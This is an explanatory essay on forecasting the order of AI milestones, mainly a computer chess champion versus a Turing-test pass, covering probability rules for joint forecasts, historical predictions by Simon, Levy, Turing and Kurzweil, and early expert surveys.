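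The pace cancels out only if it multiplies both rates by the same amount. Cheaper chips might help a chess program much more than a conversation program. Suppose there is an even chance that new chips will quadruple the rate for chess and leave the rate for the Turing test unchanged. Chess would have a 92% chance of coming first if that happens and 75% if it doesn't, or about 84% overall. A shared cause like this affects both when the milestones arrive and how likely each is to come first.

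Bandyopadhyay and Basu also considered shocks that destroy both parts at the same moment. The equivalent for milestones is a single system that achieves both at once, as Hofstadter's poetry-loving chess champion might have done. If the average waits stay at 10 and 30 years, but half of the Turing test's rate comes from systems that would reach both milestones together, then chess comes first with probability 5/7, the Turing test comes first with probability 1/7, and the two arrive together with probability 1/7. A question about order therefore needs a rule for ties if forecasters think one general-purpose system might achieve both milestones.

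### Milestones with several conditions

A conjunctive milestone is reached only when all of its conditions are met, so its date is the date on which the last condition is met. A well-known example is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about the first "weakly general AI". The AI must pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

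Date forecasts for several conditions don't determine the chance that all of them will hold by a given date, because that also depends on how the conditions are related. Suppose that each of four conditions has an 80% chance of holding by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they always hold or fail together, it is 80%. If no two ever fail together, it is 20%.

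If four conditions are independent and equally likely, a milestone that requires all four has an even chance only once each condition has reached about 84%. Its median date is therefore later than that of any single condition. Someone who concludes from four forecasts with a median of 2030 that the combined milestone has the same median is implicitly assuming full dependence.

Multiplication gives the right answer whenever each factor takes account of the earlier ones:

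P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

If meeting the first condition makes the others more likely, the factors might be 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.97, which multiply to 66%. Using 0.8 for all four is a mistake unless the conditions are independent. Forecasters dispute such independence, among other things, when someone estimates the chance of advanced AI by multiplying the probabilities of many stages.

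Dependence matters less when one condition is much harder than the rest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of Metaculus's four conditions because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the machine fail. Suppose the Turing condition has a 50% chance of being met and each of the others has a 95% chance. The chance of meeting all four is 43% if they are independent and 50% if they are fully dependent. Forecasting all four is then nearly the same as forecasting the Turing test alone.

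If the rules require one system to meet every condition, that can happen later than the last of the dates on which each condition was first met separately. Deep Blue and GPT-4.5 each reached only one of the two milestones.

### "Given A" as news and as a cause

Someone who asks for the probability of a Turing pass "given" a chess win may want to know how much more they should expect a pass if they hear that a computer has beaten the champion, or how much likelier a pass would become if somebody made the chess win happen, for example by giving IBM more money. A conditional probability answers the first question.

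In the shared-driver account, P(Turing given chess) is 0.30, compared with 0.20 before any news. The probability rises entirely because the win is evidence about the pace. A chess win is three times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, so hearing of it raises the probability of the fast world from 50% to 75%, and 75% of the fast world's 0.4 is 0.30. If a sponsor instead forced the win with a huge chess budget, the fast world would be no more likely than before, and the probability of a Turing pass would stay at 0.20.

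In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight argues that the price of a conditional bet, which counts only if a stated condition occurs, does not show that the condition causes the outcome. Dynomight jokes that traders would give someone a higher chance of being charming and good-looking if that person reads the blog, but only because such people are drawn to it. A more serious example is the estimated chance of a nuclear launch if NATO sends tanks to Ukraine. A high estimate might mean that the tanks would provoke a launch, or that NATO would send tanks only in a war that was already getting worse.

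The two readings can give different probabilities even when A causes B. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* describes a law that would raise the chance of some outcome from 5% by either three or five percentage points, with even odds. The president orders a study and signs the law only if the study shows that the effect is five points. Forcing the law through regardless would raise the chance by four points on average, to 9%. Learning that the president has signed it shows that the effect is five points, which makes the chance 10%. Developers behave like this president when they pursue a milestone because they have private reasons to think it will lead to another.

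Imagining interventions separates the two accounts, which the date forecasts could barely distinguish. Suppose a worldwide ban stopped computers from ever playing the champion. In the shared-driver account, the chance of a Turing pass would stay at 20%, because the ban would not slow progress in general. If a chess win is a strict precondition, the chance would fall to zero. Forcing a chess win is less informative. If chess is a precondition, a program would pass after a forced win only in futures where everything else the Turing test requires is in place. Those include the 20 futures in which a program passes anyway, and might include some, all or none of the 40 futures without a chess win. The chance of a Turing pass after a forced win could therefore be anything from 20% to 60%.

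Gordon's cross-impact method conflates what an event would cause with what experts would learn from it. The method grew out of *Future*, a game that he and Helmer made for an aluminium company in the mid-1960s. Each card gave an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, the back of the card listed how much the probabilities of other events went up or down. Players could also "invest" in one event to make another likelier. Later versions ran the same procedure many times on a computer, and Gordon recommends changing an event's starting probability to simulate spending on research. This makes sense only if the experts estimated what the event would cause. If they estimated how much they would learn from it, the simulation exaggerates the effect of the spending.

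News about the pace also stops being useful once a forecaster knows the pace from other sources. A forecaster who is already sure of being in the fast world should give the Turing test a probability of 0.4 whether or not a computer has beaten the chess champion.

### Rules that any set of forecasts must obey

Forecasts of several milestones can contradict each other even when each one looks reasonable on its own. The rules below hold for any milestones, however they depend on one another. When applying a rule requires more than the two date forecasts, the examples use the shared-driver account.

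| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.6 for a chess win by the deadline means 0.4 for no win |
| Extending the deadline cannot lower P(A) | A chess win has at least a 0.6 chance by any later date |
| If B requires A, P(B) ≤ P(A) | A match win is no likelier than a win in a single game |
| P(A and B) lies within the Fréchet bounds | Between 0 and 0.2 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.62 |
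| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B) | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.2 × 0.90 |
| P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20 |
| P(A before B) ≥ P(A by a date) − P(B by that date) | Chess comes first with a probability of at least 0.4 |

Forecasts about the order of three milestones also constrain each other. If A has a 75% chance of preceding B, and B has a 75% chance of preceding C, then A must have at least a 50% chance of preceding C, because there is at least a 50% chance that both orderings hold, and A precedes C whenever they do.

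Suppose the forecaster keeps 0.6 for chess and 0.2 for the Turing test, and adds that P(Turing given chess) = 0.5. Then P(both) is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is more than the 0.2 for passing the Turing test at all. The three numbers are inconsistent, because P(Turing given no chess) would have to be −0.25 to bring the total back to 0.2.

A trader could make money from this forecaster without knowing anything about AI. Assume that the forecaster will buy or sell tickets at prices equal to the stated probabilities. The trader makes three deals:

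- buys, for $0.20, a ticket that pays $1 if a program passes the Turing test;
- sells, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if a program passes the Turing test and a computer beats the champion, with the price refunded if there is no chess win;
- sells, for $0.30, half of a $1 ticket on a chess win.

The trader starts with $0.60 in hand, and the deadline then brings one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Trader receives | Trader pays | Final profit |
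|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Chess only | 0 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Turing only | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| Neither | 0 | $0.50 | $0.10 |

The forecaster loses at least ten cents whatever happens. To repair the forecasts, the forecaster could, for example, lower P(Turing given chess) to one third, raise P(Turing) to 0.3 or lower P(chess) to 0.4. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer any of these changes. Gordon thought that only the people who made the judgements could decide which one to change, and he considered what they learned from doing so one of the main benefits of his method.

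Conditional probabilities can be inconsistent with each other even when each is within its own limits. In an example table in Gordon's guide, event 1 has a starting probability of 0.25 and event 2 has one of 0.40. If event 2 happens, the probability of event 1 rises to 0.60, and if event 1 happens, the probability of event 2 rises to 0.50. Each figure is possible by itself, but P(both) is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 when calculated from the first and 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 when calculated from the second, so they cannot both be conditional probabilities. They could both be estimates of causal effects, since two events may influence each other by different amounts. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, had already set out which sets of probabilities are admissible and expressed misgivings about how practitioners used the method.

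In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how badly a set of forecasts breaks the rules by the profit the trader is guaranteed. They asked language models for probabilities on logically related questions and tested the answers against ten rules, including most of those above. They did not count small violations, because a reasonable forecaster might say 48% one day and 50% the next. By that standard, the gap between 0.30 and 0.33 that separates a shared driver from a strict precondition could easily be noise.

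Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. For some rules, including the one for conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the contradictions, its accuracy did not improve. Inconsistency is a sign of poor forecasting, but a forecaster can remove it without learning anything more about the milestones.

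## How past forecasts for chess and the Turing test turned out

A forecaster can check immediately whether a set of probabilities is contradictory, but can't learn how accurate they were until the milestones are reached. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so we now know how many years off each dated forecast of that event was. Forecasts of the Turing test are harder to score, because people still disagree about which event, if any, counted as a pass.

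### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In a 1957 talk, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would become chess champion. He and Newell published them in 1958. Five months after Deep Blue's victory, Sullivan (1997) quoted all four in a mailing-list message, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, and tried to score them.

| Prediction for 1967 | Closest event | Year |
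|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program solves the Robbins problem | 1996 |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | None agreed | |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or statements about the characteristics of programs | None agreed | |

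All four predictions missed the deadline. If the Robbins problem counts, the theorem came a year before the chess win. Herbert Robbins posed this algebra problem in the 1930s, and software at Argonne National Laboratory found the proof. As Sullivan noted, the software did not discover the theorem, so it did only half of what Simon and Newell predicted, and chess came first if discovery is required.

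Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks. The usual candidate for fulfilling it is Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by the composer David Cope. In 1997 listeners at the University of Oregon mistook one of its pieces for Bach, but that doesn't show that critics accepted its music.

Forecasts can easily change when people copy them, as the psychology prediction did. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) ends the prediction at "qualitative statements" and omits the words that limit these to statements about computer programs, so almost any psychological theory would satisfy the shorter version.

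The chess prediction also made an exception in case the rules barred programs, and a defender could invoke it because FIDE, the world chess federation, did not give programs titles. That would be a poor excuse for 1967, when the best programs could beat club players but not masters. People also disagreed about whether Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov fulfilled the prediction. Crocker (1997), replying to Sullivan, thought it did not, because IBM had prepared Deep Blue specifically for Kasparov and it would probably have lost to someone with a very different style.

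In 1998, a philosopher writing about the Turing test asked Simon for a reference for his prediction about chess. Simon replied that his four predictions had nothing to do with that test. He called them a highly successful exercise in futurology and said that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

The four misses should not count as separate failures, because Simon and Newell based all the predictions on how fast their own research was advancing. One mistake about that pace would have made all of them too early. They also gave all four the same deadline, so they did not predict which would come first.

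### Bets and guesses on a computer champion

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, argued with John McCarthy about how soon a program could beat him, and offered to bet £500 that none would within ten years. McCarthy took half of the bet and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half, according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), though other accounts name Newell as one of those who bet against Levy. Levy won in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). The program won one game, which *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) lists as the first computer win over a master.

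Levy's ten-year forecast was right, but his predictions for later years were wrong. In about 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction, and he doubted that any program would become an international master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* pairs these remarks with a 1979 interview in which he was by then sure that a computer would eventually be champion. The Hooded Utilitarian recounts that he also offered $1,000 for a program that could beat him, and that *Omni* magazine added $4,000. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, won the money in 1989 by beating him in all four games.

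A larger set of guesses comes from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a computer would defeat the human world champion. Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn published the answers in a 1991 book. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, repeats some of them. The mean was 2005, excluding answers of "never", and Whitley put the median at about 2000.

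Robert Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz had twice won that championship, gave the year 2000 as his answer in Edmonton. In the 1993 discussion he moved his date to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent years trying to get his program to recognise when an isolated passed pawn, one with no enemy pawn in its way and no friendly pawn beside it, was a strength and when it was a burden. Two weeks before the discussion, his program had tied up its pieces defending such a pawn and was lucky to draw. Hyatt concluded that programs already searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge. He thought Deep Blue's tactics might become nearly overwhelming if it could look 14 half-moves ahead, but he doubted it could.

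The table scores these forecasts and several others against the 1997 match, unless a forecast was about a different event. "Too early" means the forecast date came before the event.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Levy | 1968 | No program beats him within ten years | He won in 1978 and lost in 1989 | Correct |
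| Levy | About 1973 | No international master program before 2000 | A program passed the required rating in 1988 | At least 12 years too late |
| Levy, from a graph of ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Kasparov | 1988 | No computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen in 1988 | At least 12 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Thought's designer | 1989 | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
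| Larry Kaufman, chess master | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 | 2 years too early |
| Median in Edmonton | 1989 | About 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Levy, in Edmonton | 1989 | 2014 | 1997 | 17 years too late |
| David Cahlander, in Edmonton | 1989 | Never | 1997 | Wrong |
| Jim Adams | 1990 | By 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | By 2000 | 1997 | Correct |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 1997 | 13 to 23 years too late |

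Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall in an article about the chess computer Deep Thought that Kasparov said "No way" in January 1988 when asked whether a computer could beat a grandmaster. Larsen, a grandmaster, lost to Deep Thought that same year. Adams, of the Association for Computing Machinery, made his forecast in COMPUTE! (1990), just after Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has since usually said that his 1990 forecast was 1998, which is also a good guess.

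In the newsgroup discussion, Don Wedding asked whether "defeat" meant a single game or a match, and then forecast 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. He was right about the game but 23 years too late about the match, because he overestimated how much stronger a machine would need to become to win one. Paul Rubin also correctly forecast 1996 for a game, but he thought no match would ever take place because a champion who had lost a game would refuse to play one. Kasparov kept playing after his 1996 loss, and he lost a match in 1997.

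In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established the Fredkin Prize at Carnegie Mellon University. It offered $5,000 for the first program to reach master level, $10,000 for the first to reach international master level and $100,000 for the first to beat the world champion, but set no dates for these milestones. Belle's makers won the smallest prize in the early 1980s, Deep Thought's team won the next in 1989 and Deep Blue's team won the largest in 1997. That the prizes were won in order of difficulty is not evidence of forecasting skill, because a program good enough to beat the champion would also be good enough to reach the lower levels.

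### Rating trends against expert judgement

The table includes two forecasts by Levy of when a chess program would reach championship level. In 1986 he drew a line through the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended it, which gave 1994. Three years later, when asked for his own opinion, he said 2014. It happened in 1997, so the first forecast was three years too early and the second was 17 years too late.

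Levy returned to the comparison after Deep Blue's victory. In *Crystal Balls* (1997), he went through two decades of predictions to find out who had been nearly right and how far off they were. He then compared these educated guesses with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions that programs examined per second and the other from their yearly gain in playing strength. He wanted to know whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it was one of the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

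The yearly method needs only a few ratings. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2200 as the usual threshold for a master and 2552 as Deep Thought's rating when it reached grandmaster level. Cray Blitz earned the first master rating for a machine in 1981, and Deep Thought reached 2552 seven years later, so the best machines gained about 50 points a year. At that rate, they would have passed Kasparov's eventual peak of 2851 in 1994, the same year Levy read off his graph.

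Extrapolating from computer speed takes more steps. A faster machine can look further ahead, but each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions it must search by about six, even with alpha–beta search. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's makers, had the program play against itself at different depths and found that each extra half-move was worth about 200 rating points. Doubling the speed therefore adds about 0.39 of a half-move, or 77 points. If speed doubles every 18 months, the machine gains about 52 points a year, almost exactly the rise seen in the ratings.

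The agreement did not hold at higher speeds. Deep Thought examined roughly 700,000 positions a second, and by the same arithmetic a machine about 15 times faster, at ten million a second, should have matched Kasparov's peak rating. In 1996 Deep Blue examined about 100 million a second and lost its match against him. At the 200 million it reached in 1997, the formula gives it a rating of nearly 3200. Regan used a later chess program to judge the quality of its moves in the 1997 match and estimated its rating at 2850, give or take 190. Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon had already found that extra depth brought smaller gains beyond seven half-moves, so a forecaster who assumed a constant 200 points per half-move would have overestimated the gains from faster chips.

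As late as 1990, researchers drew opposite forecasts from this kind of evidence. Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon concluded from a large set of self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce championship-level play in the foreseeable future. Hsu's team, a separate group at the same university, expected a search of 14 or 15 half-moves to bring a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell co-wrote both teams' papers. Regan places the actual result between the two projections, but Hsu's team was right that a computer would soon beat the champion.

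Even a forecast based on a good trend can be uncertain by several years, since an uncertainty of 190 rating points equals almost four years of progress at 50 points a year. Strong programs in the 1980s played too few games against humans to be rated precisely. Games between programs are plentiful, and AI Impacts used them to track the best program on standard hardware from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled only about four years of ordinary progress and coincided with both a new program and faster test computers. This trend makes it reasonable to extrapolate a chess program's strength, but a forecaster still has to work out where the human champion would be on the same scale.

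Forecasters had no series of results for the Turing test comparable to the one for chess. The Loebner Prize produced annual results for almost three decades, but the organisers kept changing the judges and the length of the conversations. A rise in scores could have meant better chatbots or more lenient judges. Forecasters therefore had to guess how fast chatbots were improving and also how far they were from passing, which chess forecasters could see for their machines.

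### Turing's two forecasts

Turing gave two estimates that seem to contradict each other. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the contestants correctly after five minutes. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years".

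Turing's 1950 and 1952 estimates are compatible because they describe different tests. The 1950 test requires a machine to pass as human for five minutes with an average interrogator, while the 1952 test lets a jury ask any question. But the difference in difficulty was smaller than Turing thought. GPT-4.5 passed a 2025 experiment that had no forbidden topics, although the conversations were short. Measured against that experiment, the 1950 forecast was 25 years too early and the 1952 forecast was at least 27 years too late.

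Turing was right about the hardware. Ordinary personal computers had more than 125 megabytes of storage by 2000, but developers still did not know how to program them to converse.

How wrong Turing's 1950 forecast was also depends on which contest one accepts as a fair test. At the first Loebner contest, in 1991, the organisers restricted each contestant to a single topic, so judges could not test what else a program knew. A program called PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. If that result counts, Turing's date was nine years too late. In 2008, without that restriction, a program called Elbot fooled three of 12 judges. It needed one more to reach the 30% in Turing's forecast, and half of the judges to win the Loebner silver medal, which nobody ever won.

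In 2014, Eugene Goostman fooled ten of 30 judges, passing the 30% mark in Turing's forecast, although critics objected that this was not the pass mark in his test. By that measure, the forecast was 14 years too early. The evidence is weak, though, because a program that fools only a quarter of judges on average would still fool ten or more out of 30 about 20% of the time.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
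|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | 30% of identifications wrong after five minutes by about 2000 | 2014 or 2025 | 14 or 25 years too early |
| Turing | 1952 | At least 100 years with no questions barred | 2025, if short conversations count | At least 27 years too late |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | A pass that no informed person questions, between 2020 and 2070 | Open | |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A pass by 2029 | Open, unless short tests count | |
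| Mitchell Kapor | 2002 | No pass by the end of 2029 under agreed rules | Open | |

### Kurzweil's dates and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil first forecast when a machine would pass the Turing test in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, the 1990 book that also contains his chess forecast. He predicted a date between 2020 and 2070, by a standard strict enough that no reasonable person familiar with the field would question the result. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he gave the date as 2029, and he kept it in later books, including one in 2024.

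In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, registered it as the first bet on its website Long Bets. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity, which is the Electronic Frontier Foundation for Kapor and his own foundation for Kurzweil. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine could not convincingly fake under sustained questioning. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and researchers to learn enough about how the brain works to copy its methods.

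The two men agreed on unusually detailed rules:

- Three judges each interview four contestants, a computer and three humans, by text.
- Each interview lasts two hours, so a full trial involves 24 hours of conversation.
- Contestants may invent a life history and do not have to tell the truth.
- Each judge then decides whether each contestant is human or a machine, and ranks all four from least to most human.
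- The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Its median rank must also equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three humans.

The computer has to meet both of the last two conditions, which makes the bet a small conjunctive milestone. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they choose, sit on the committee that oversees the test.

With only three judges, even a perfect imitation could fail by chance. If the judges can't tell the contestants apart and each picks one of the four at random as the machine, the computer has a 75% chance of convincing any one judge and an 84% chance of convincing at least two, before its ranking is considered.

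The bet is still open in October 2026, with just over three years to run. GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 did not settle it, because nobody in that experiment questioned the model for two hours. Kurzweil can win as soon as a computer passes a trial that meets the rules, but Kapor has to wait for the deadline. Someone who thinks the Turing test has already been passed can still expect Kapor to win, if they doubt that a current system would pass after two hours of questioning or that anyone will arrange a valid trial in time.

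### Who expected chess to come first

Kurzweil is the clearest example of a forecaster who committed to the right order. In 1990 he expected a computer chess champion by 2000 and a convincing pass of the Turing test no earlier than 2020, so chess had to come first if both forecasts were right. He gave no probabilities, but confident forecasts about dates this far apart imply a confident forecast about order. For example, a forecaster who gives chess a 90% chance by 2000 and the Turing test a 5% chance by then must give chess at least an 85% chance of coming first.

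He based this on a difference between the two tasks. He thought that a program could play chess by applying a single method, search, on ever faster hardware, but that pattern recognition, which he considered essential to intelligence in general, belonged to a class of problems with no unifying formula. In *Turing's Prophecy*, a 1995 talk, Kurzweil (2001) added an argument much like Moravec's: computers of the 1950s and 1960s could already prove theorems and play respectable chess, but they could not tell a dog from a cat, as any five-year-old can.

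By 1990, though, it was fairly easy to predict that the chess milestone would come before the Turing test. Deep Thought had beaten grandmasters, and no chatbot could sustain an open conversation. The same prediction would have been much more impressive in 1957, when no program was good at either chess or conversation.

Simon came close to predicting that a computer would become chess champion before one passed the Turing test. In the talk with his four predictions, he gave a computer ten years to become champion but said only that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". This suggests that he expected chess to come first, though he later told Rapaport that he was not thinking of the Turing test. Turing gave a date for success at the imitation game but not for a computer chess champion. Hofstadter speculated the opposite of Simon's order in 1979, suggesting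 that a champion program would already have general intelligence.

Published dates for the Turing test show little effect from Deep Blue's victory. Hofstadter changed his mind about what chess requires but gave no new date for machine conversation. Simon stood by his predictions. Between 1990 and 1999, Kurzweil replaced his range of 2020 to 2070 with 2029, but he justified the new date by computing power and brain research, not by the match.

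Kurzweil might have had a reason to move his Turing test date if he thought the same pace governed both milestones. In 1990 he expected chess within ten years, and it took seven. If progress in general was faster by that ratio, the middle of his Turing range would be about 38 years away instead of 55, in 2028 or 2029. This is probably the same date as his later forecast only by coincidence. If his chess forecast was really for 1998, as he later said, the same calculation gives 2038. Kurzweil was also already following the speed and price of computers, so he would have learned little about the pace from the chess match.

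### What the record can show

The largest study of past AI forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), is mostly about human-level AI rather than chess or the Turing test. It used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The forecasts often differed by fifty years. Those by experts and non-experts were similar, with 21 of the 62 expert forecasts and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away.

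Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern of waiting times. They took this as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. This is a reason for caution, but a forecast of "twenty years" that was wrong in 1960 could be right if made half a century later. The experts in their data disagreed and often chose similar waiting times, and most of the forecasts could not yet be scored for accuracy.

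Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts fits the contrast between chess and conversation better than their data do. They argue that people predict more accurately when they get quick feedback and can divide a problem into parts, and that people are better at predicting grind, meaning a known amount of work, than new insights. By the late 1980s, chess needed mostly grind, and regular tournaments showed whether it was working, while conversation still needed ideas that nobody had. Even though progress in chess could be measured, the Edmonton guesses ranged from 1994 to never.

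Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that models generally beat expert judgement. Levy's graph is a good example. They also had volunteers assess predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book and found his record surprisingly good, though his own assessment of it was inaccurate. Neither finding makes 2029 a safe date for passing the Turing test, because a good record on ordinary technologies is only modest evidence about that test, and Kurzweil made only one chess forecast.

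The most quoted forecasts are a biased sample. In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was studying the risks of advanced AI, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that people commonly exaggerate the early hype. For example, Simon claimed in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky a forecast that machines would reach average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, including the name "Ronald Turing".

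Simon's chess forecast has also been misquoted. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* says he predicted that a computer would beat a grandmaster. That happened in 1988, so the misquotation makes his forecast look 21 years late instead of 30. Armstrong and Sotala quote Turing's 30% in their introduction but later list his forecast as an AI passing the Turing test by 2000, which is a stronger claim than he made.

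Forecasts that were too cautious are much less famous than those that were too optimistic. Measuring errors in years also makes distant forecasts look worse than near ones, so it helps to compare each forecaster's expected wait with the actual wait.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess, 1957 | 10 years | 40 years |
| Levy's graph, 1986 | 8 years | 11 years |
| Levy's own guess, 1989 | 25 years | 8 years |
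| Hyatt on chess, 1993 | 17 to 27 years | 4 years |
| Turing on five-minute conversations, 1950 | 50 years | 64 or 75 years |

Simon expected the wait to be a quarter as long as it was. Hyatt had far more experience with chess programs and was writing only four years before the match, but expected a wait at least four times as long as the actual one. Turing's forecast is often cited as an example of early optimism, but it was proportionally about as accurate as Levy's graph.

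A bigger collection would not necessarily be more representative. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Many of the forecasters knew and influenced each other. He also noted that most early AI researchers published no forecast, perhaps because the sceptics had less reason to write one.

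The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI methods in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser judged the critique largely correct in hindsight, but could not be sure that he would have recognised the better arguments at the time. Kurzweil cites the same report as claiming that machines would never match human skill at chess. If Kurzweil reads it correctly, Dreyfus's case shows that a critic can be right about the weaknesses of current methods and wrong about a particular milestone.

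The record is weakest on the order of the two milestones, because it contains only one outcome, which is that chess came first. Suppose one forecaster gave chess a 90% chance of coming first and another gave it 60%. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now put 60% on the first forecaster's view and 40% on the second's, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) is 0.6. Someone who was right for a bad reason would get the same credit as Kurzweil. To tell a good judge of order from a lucky one, an observer would need forecasts of many pairs of milestones, made before either milestone in each pair had happened.

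## What expert surveys say about the order of milestones

Surveys of AI researchers contain many implicit forecasts of the order of milestones. The organisers ask experts when they expect several milestones to be reached but rarely ask which will come first, so readers have to infer the order from the dates.

### Early polls

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues thought up products that AI research might lead to and asked experts when each would arrive (*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, 1973). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

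The experts were asked for two dates per product, one for a prototype and one for a commercial version. Which date is used can change the gap between two milestones, and sometimes their order. IBM built Deep Blue for its matches with Kasparov, whom it beat in 1997, and never sold it. A program for ordinary computers didn't overtake the best human rating until 2006. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and was a commercial product that same year. The gap between the chess and Turing test milestones is therefore 28 years for prototypes but about 19 for products.

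A Delphi study collects dates for separate events but reveals little about how those events are connected. Gordon and Helmer used the method at the RAND Corporation for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), and later devised the cross-impact method to ask about those connections. Most surveys of AI researchers since then have collected only dates.

Firschein and colleagues also reprinted the results of another poll, which is easy to confuse with their own study. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* puts the median estimate at 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, but notes that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from. The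 poll asked about only one milestone, so it doesn't show what order respondents expected milestones to occur in.

### The AGI-09 survey

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups. All but four said that they were actively doing AI research. They dated four milestones:

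- holding a conversation well enough to pass the Turing test;
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is eight or nine years old;
- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality;
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence.

For the Turing test, the median participant gave a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). When some participants asked which version of the test the organisers meant, they were told to assume an hour's conversation instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might game the shorter test. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, between the 10% and 50% dates, but its conversations were much shorter than an hour, so the result does not show whether AI has reached the milestone those participants were forecasting.

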